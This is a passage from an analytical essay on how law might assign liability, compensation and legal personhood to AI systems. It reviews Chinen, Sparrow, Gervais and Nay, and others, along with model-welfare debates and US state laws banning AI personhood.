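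*Punishing Robots* accepts that an unfeeling machine cannot suffer retribution but argues that retribution has little value except as a deterrent. States often give it up for peace, as the Allies did when they granted immunity to Emperor Hirohito of Japan. This argument is a good reply to the claim that a weapon that nobody can punish must stay out of war. It is less effective against Sparrow's view of what holding a machine responsible involves, because a mechanic who repairs a faulty brake has not held the brake responsible. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023) answers Sparrow more directly by arguing that engineers will someday be able to build military robots that respond to moral criticism and would be blameworthy for their wrongs.

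Punishment may also serve victims, and Mulligan, in *Revenge Against Robots*, treats their satisfaction as a reason to punish a robot. Chinen cites some evidence that blame matters to injured people apart from money. Jason Thompson and colleagues surveyed 934 road accident survivors covered by no-fault compensation, which gave everyone largely the same access to money and treatment. Those who thought someone else was responsible had worse outcomes. Chinen infers that compensation alone may not make victims whole, but he admits it is unclear whether punishing the people they blamed would have helped. It is even more doubtful that punishing a machine would help.

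### Making the machine pay

Compensation seems the easiest purpose to serve, because money helps a victim whether or not the payer feels the loss. Chinen describes several ways to provide it. The law could require minimum capital for each machine. A register could record the damage each machine causes, and the machine's owner, its operator or a common fund would presumably pay. Courts could also extend the rule that makes employers liable for their workers' acts, treating the machine as the worker. Solum suggested that an AI could insure itself against its own misconduct. He acknowledged that insurance might not cover every case, and thought the importance of this gap depended partly on the purpose of punishment.

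Chinen objects that the money in all these schemes comes from humans unless machines can earn and keep their own income. Naming the machine as the defendant therefore does not remove the problem of associational responsibility, because the choice of who pays still has to be justified. Chinen softens the objection when the payer is a corporation, since its shareholders profit from the machine and it may be fair for them to receive smaller dividends after an accident.

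Suppose, for example, that a machine causes $1 million of harm and holds $200,000 of capital, all of it from its owner. If only the machine is liable, the victim receives $200,000 and bears the other $800,000. If the owner is strictly liable and can afford to pay, the victim receives the full $1 million. In both cases humans bear the whole loss, and the machine's legal status affects only how much each of them bears.

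The capital can still help the victim when the owner has little money. If the owner has only $50,000 and the judgment is $1 million, the victim would recover more from the machine's $200,000. This is a reason to require the capital in addition to the owner's liability, so that it guarantees a minimum payment without limiting the total.

### Separate assets and careless owners

Low and colleagues argue that making an AI system a legal person would shield the assets of its manufacturers, programmers and users from claims by the people it injures. This would create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the loss. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that AI persons without assets of their own would be effectively judgment-proof, meaning a victim could win in court and collect nothing.

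Suppose the machine in the invented example has a 1% chance each year of causing the $1 million accident, and a precaution costing $4,000 a year would halve that chance. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents an average of $5,000 of harm a year, but whether the owner gains by buying it depends on the legal rule.

| Rule | Victim receives | Owner's average yearly saving from the precaution | Does the $4,000 precaution pay? |
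|---|---|---|---|
| Owner strictly liable | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Only the machine liable, with $200,000 of capital | $200,000 | $1,000 | No |
| The same, with compulsory insurance for the remaining $800,000 and a premium that reflects the risk | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| The same, with a flat premium | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | No |

Compulsory insurance therefore fully covers the victim's shortfall, but it preserves the incentive to take care only if the insurer can observe precautions and lower the premium for them. Asaro doubts that this will be easy. Actuaries must be able to assess the risks, which may require some way of making the machines predictable, and catastrophic risks may be unmanageable even then. One fault in a widely copied program could also produce thousands of claims at once. Asaro expects that the large and uncertain risk created by strict liability would discourage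 some firms from producing useful machines and bankrupt others.

Defenders of separate assets can reply that limited companies already create the same hazard. Low and colleagues answer that this is no reason to make a known problem worse. *Property/Personhood and AI* (2024) adds that the demand for separating assets does not apply to AI systems as it does to corporations. Still, the comparison with companies shows that denying legal status to machines would not be enough to remove the hazard, since an owner could still put a dangerous machine into a company with little money.

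### Machines that earn their own money

Chinen's objection does not apply to machines that keep their own income, and later proposals use this exception. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name and pay damages from them. The AI systems would have a reason to avoid harm, because each payment would leave them fewer resources for their goals. The owners could also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

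This arrangement would put the incentive on whatever makes the decisions, as Hall's fine was meant to do. But it does not fully answer Chinen's objection, because a payment from the A-corp also reduces the value of its owners' stakes. Their loss is easier to justify than that of an engineer or a passenger, since they chose to invest and can expect the profits.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe an AI that earns enough to cover its server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies, so no owner is left to pay. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell when its owners fail to appear. A court could likewise seize the AI's operating capital or "arrest" its software. The money would not come from an owner, but the victim could recover only what the AI had saved or what its software would sell for.

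## Whether the law should make machines legal persons

Several of the scholars Chinen reviews would let an injured person sue the machine itself, much as one can already sue a ship or a company. The machine would become a legal person, which is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. A legal person need not be human, conscious, or able to deserve blame.

### The practical case

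In his interview with AI and Faith, Chinen said that the law treats ships and corporations as persons for almost purely pragmatic reasons, so that creditors and injured people can bring claims. The ship is the weaker precedent because, as Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, an action against a ship is only a device for reaching owners who are absent or unknown. The United States once sued 422 casks of wine in the same way, although the casks had no duties. A company owns property and owes damages in its own right, but it acts through human directors and employees.

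Chopra and White doubt that victims could often prove software defective, and they think it would be useful to hold the machine itself liable. Some object that a machine has no mind, but Chopra and White reply that liability often depends on what someone did, regardless of what that person was thinking. Where mental states do matter, they regard them as constructions the law uses to decide when an act deserves a sanction. They also call it a category mistake to equate legal with moral responsibility, so in their view a court could find a robot liable even if it did not meet every condition for moral blame.

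These arguments show that the law could make a machine a person, but not that it needs to. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) take a similar view of mental states but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that legal intent has never simply described what someone was thinking, and that courts infer, impute and sometimes invent it to allocate blame and manage risk. A court could therefore treat an AI system's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the people or company behind the system.

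Ugo Pagallo has a narrower aim. He would give contracting programs legal personhood to justify enforcing the contracts they make. That enforcement is hard to justify under agency law because a program is not a person. Gervais and Nay count electronic-agent contracting among the doctrines that already attribute a program's conduct to a human principal. If they are right, solving Pagallo's problem requires at most a change in contract law.

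The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt writes that "moral agency is not necessarily the golden standard of personhood", and that it may be justified to hold an entity accountable without it, because the victim would receive compensation and liability would fall more fairly on the other wrongdoers. For example, if a driver and her car cause an accident together and the law recognizes only the driver as a wrongdoer, she may have to pay the car's share as well as her own. But if the car were also liable, some other human would usually have to pay its share. Hildebrandt's second reason works only if it is fairer for that person, perhaps the manufacturer, to pay than for the driver, and in that case a court could hold that person liable directly.

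Chinen grants that legal status has practical advantages and lets lawmakers avoid almost metaphysical questions about consciousness and free will. He adds that it does not settle all the moral issues, because once a machine has duties, people will ask whether it should also have rights.

### From duties to rights

Duties and rights are connected partly for practical reasons. A machine that must pay damages needs something to pay with. Chinen said in the interview that making a machine open to claims therefore almost gives it a kind of property right, which he described as taking "baby steps in the direction of personhood". Liebman (2026) reasons similarly in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that AI systems subject to money judgments would probably need the right to own property, and that criminal liability might bring a right to due process.

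How far these steps lead depends partly on what a legal person is. Liebman describes two leading theories. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate elements, such as fundamental rights and the ability to be held liable, so a machine could own money and owe damages without having a right to life or a vote.

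Alexander, Simon and Pinard deny that corporate status is a step towards human status. They distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, from non-fictional persons, such as human beings. The law creates fictional persons, gives them whatever rights suit public policy, and can dissolve them, whereas it recognizes non-fictional persons, whose basic rights depend on what they are. This recognition, which they call legal identity, brings rights that a state may not simply withdraw, such as the right to life and freedom from slavery. Since no legal procedure turns a company into a human being, they warn against treating corporate status for AI as an easier first step.

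This is persuasive as an account of legal categories, but Chinen worries about what people will demand. The authors themselves note that corporations in some jurisdictions have human rights such as freedom of speech, though they remain fictional persons. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) take this risk seriously in *The Rights Monster*, arguing that personhood for frontier AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". One of their recommendations is to avoid the slippery slope.

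Chinen sees conceptual problems with both views of where rights come from. If a legislature creates them, it can presumably take them away. If they belong to anything with a certain quality, such as intelligence, someone must identify the quality that gives humans their rights and decide whether everything else that has it should have rights too. He also notes that commentators rely on old ideas of rank. Some compare intelligent machines to animals or children, and others use the law of slavery to work out when a human should be responsible for a robot. Alexander and her co-authors treat slavery as a warning against such intermediate statuses, because the law treated slaves as persons in some respects and as objects in others.

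### Whether a machine could matter morally

A machine might also have a claim to protection because it is a moral patient, a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. Robert Sparrow sets a very high bar for this. In *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), he imagines a hospital that has lost most of its power and must choose between keeping a human patient alive and keeping an intelligent computer running. The computer has the moral standing of a person only if this choice is as hard as one between two human patients. This is a reasonable test of equality with humans, but it is of little use for judging lesser forms of moral status, since a dog would presumably fail it and people can still wrong a dog by being cruel to it.

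The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that anything that exists as a coherent body of information deserves some ethical consideration, however slight. This includes animals, the environment and computers. His theory treats the loss of information as other theories treat suffering. But a spreadsheet seems to qualify too, so Floridi would need some further way to decide how much consideration it deserves relative to a hospital patient. Most practical questions would depend on that ranking.

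David Gunkel, whose book *The Machine Question* (2012) is Chinen's source for Floridi's view, objects to any search for a common denominator because he thinks it overlooks differences among the beings that share the chosen quality and excludes those that lack it. He then considers an ethics of concern for the other, drawn from scholars influenced by the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, and finds that it always leaves machines out. Gunkel concludes that nobody can finally answer whether machines deserve moral consideration, but that people should keep asking because the question helps them understand their own ideas about ethics. A court deciding whether a machine may own money has to give an answer, though it can decide that one issue without settling the rest.

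Chinen does not choose between these positions. He expects calls to treat machines as moral agents to grow stronger because of the success of better-behaved machines, practical proposals for legal status, and the habit of attributing human traits to machines. One of the robots he cites was designed to imitate bruising. He does not endorse these calls by predicting them. In the interview he expected arguments that AI systems are like people once researchers built rough equivalents of emotion and pain, but said that treating them as people "seems very far in the future to me".

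### The dispute about model welfare

Some of the developments Chinen described have come quickly. Tony Rost reports in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that Anthropic researchers published work that April on emotion-like representations inside the company's model. The researchers say these representations drive the model's behaviour, but caution that the findings do not show whether language models feel anything.

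On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, Business Standard reported. The ban took effect on November 12. It covers only extreme cases, and users may still express ordinary frustration, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he had also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models will be very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters. The argument about control does not depend on his claim that models cannot suffer. If they could, the danger would be a reason not to build them, but it would not show that cruelty to existing models was harmless.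 The argument about control also applies more directly to what developers teach a model than to rules for users, although a model might learn about those rules from its training text.

The ban only partly supports Chinen's forecast. A leading developer now takes seriously the possibility that its models matter morally, and a rival's head of AI thinks the idea important enough to oppose in public. But Chinen expected calls to treat machines as moral agents, strengthened by proposals to give them legal duties. Anthropic's ban restricts its users and gives the models no property and no standing to sue. It most resembles a law against cruelty to animals, and Alexander, Simon and Pinard point out that such laws protect an animal's welfare while still classifying it as an object. Concern for machines can therefore grow without the law moving towards making them persons. The ban also doesn't refute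 Chinen's remark about the distant future, because protecting something that might suffer is a much smaller step than treating it as a person.

### What legislatures have done

Legislatures have mostly rejected personhood. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of handling liability for robots. One was eventually to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", which would have to make good any damage they caused. Chinen's article does not discuss this proposal.

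More than 150 experts objected in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018, arguing that the proposal overestimated what robots could do and that no existing kind of legal status suited them. The status of a natural person would give robots human rights, they said, and the status of a company or trust would still require humans to direct or manage them. The Commission did not create the proposed status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

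Several American states have prohibited AI personhood. Idaho was the first, in 2022, with a law that also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". In 2024, Utah barred any governmental entity from granting or recognizing AI personhood. In April 2026, Tennessee excluded AI, software and machines of any type from its code's definition of "person", according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

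Rost counts at least nine states whose legislatures have introduced or enacted such laws, but some of these efforts have not produced a ban. Liebman notes that North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition from its bill and passed only a general definition of "person". HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2, but the bill stalled in the Senate.

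The first of these laws had little to do with the arguments of Chopra and White. Liebman reports that Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned that groups were using personhood to block the use of natural resources. She also told her colleagues about a tree that owns itself, an orangutan with legal personhood and a robot brothel. In *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry (2025) finds that the legislators behind the Idaho and Utah laws equated personhood with being genetically human. She points out that this view cannot explain why both states still treat corporations as persons.

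Kalantry, a colleague of Chinen's at Seattle University, opposes AI personhood because it could shield developers from claims. Some scholars reply that courts could "pierce the veil", meaning they would disregard a company's separate status and make the people behind it pay. Kalantry answers that courts seldom do this even to companies. Claudio Zucca, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), adds that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create. An owner could get around a minimum capital requirement for each entity by splitting one business among many of them, each with little money.

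Rost accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but he thinks the bans are too categorical. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some inner experience within a decade. None of the state laws expires or requires a scientific review. Rost would add a ten-year limit, or a duty to reconsider if a body such as the National Academies reported a material change in the science. He exaggerates when he writes that the laws close the question permanently, because a later legislature can repeal them, but his remedies would have few drawbacks.

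Denying that a machine is a person also does not determine which human should pay. California has addressed part of that problem separately, with a law that Kalantry says stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. A proposal by Adrielle Camuel, a state representative in Kentucky, would combine the two approaches. It would confirm that AI is not a person and prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

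### Alternatives to corporate status

Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law and AI and his co-authors would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, they propose that developers design agents for high-stakes settings to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the user's goals. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is feasible because AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language, so developers would not have to translate each rule into code.

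The proposal looks contradictory on the orthodox theory, under which anything with a legal duty is already a legal person. The bundle theory makes better sense of it, because a machine could have the duty without the other elements of personhood. The harder problem is what happens when an agent breaks the law. If the developer pays, the duty works much like a product safety standard, but sanctioning the agent itself raises all the difficulties of punishing machines.

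Gervais and Nay avoid this problem by leaving responsibility with humans. They separate an AI system's legal status from who answers for its conduct and how to govern it. They also propose factors for deciding when a court should treat that conduct as intentional. They conclude that attributing the conduct to a human principal serves the practical purposes of personhood without its "normative freight".

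Alexander, Simon and Pinard are concerned with more advanced machines. They ask which status would keep the law as a whole most coherent, and think that classifying the AI systems of 2025 as objects is still adequate. But people may one day want to marry companion robots or leave them an inheritance, which they couldn't do if the robots were classified as objects. They tentatively conclude that legal identity would suit a restricted class of future systems with sufficiently human-like capabilities.

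This conclusion relies heavily on coherence, but the law could also stay coherent by refusing to recognize such marriages. Legal identity would bring freedom from slavery, so presumably nobody could own the machine. The authors hold that the rights of non-fictional persons depend on what kind of beings they are, yet their argument deliberately does not assume that the machines will be sentient or have moral status. Without some such claim, it is hard to see what the law would be recognizing.

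### Chinen's hard case

Chinen thinks existing law could cope fairly well with machines that had become the legal equals of humans. The world would be radically different, but a court could treat such a machine like any other individual who works in a large organization. At the other extreme, a simple machine is just a tool. He thinks the hard case is a machine in between. Its decisions are too sophisticated to attribute to any human, but it is not autonomous enough to merit legal agency, let alone moral agency.

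Legal personhood would give the victim of such a machine a defendant, and perhaps some money, but it would not make the machine any more blameworthy. Attributing the harm to a human principal would also give the victim a defendant, usually a richer one. But a principal who could not have prevented the harm would then be responsible by association, which Chinen finds hard to justify. California's rule has the same limitation, because it stops a company from arguing in its defense that its system acted autonomously, even when that is true.

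Either solution may suffice for a car accident, but not for a war crime. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians whom no officer meant to kill, a court could follow Gervais and Nay in treating the weapon's conduct as intentional, but it would still have to decide whose crime it was. Attributing the intention to the commander would convict him of a choice he did not make, which the requirement of a guilty mind exists to prevent.
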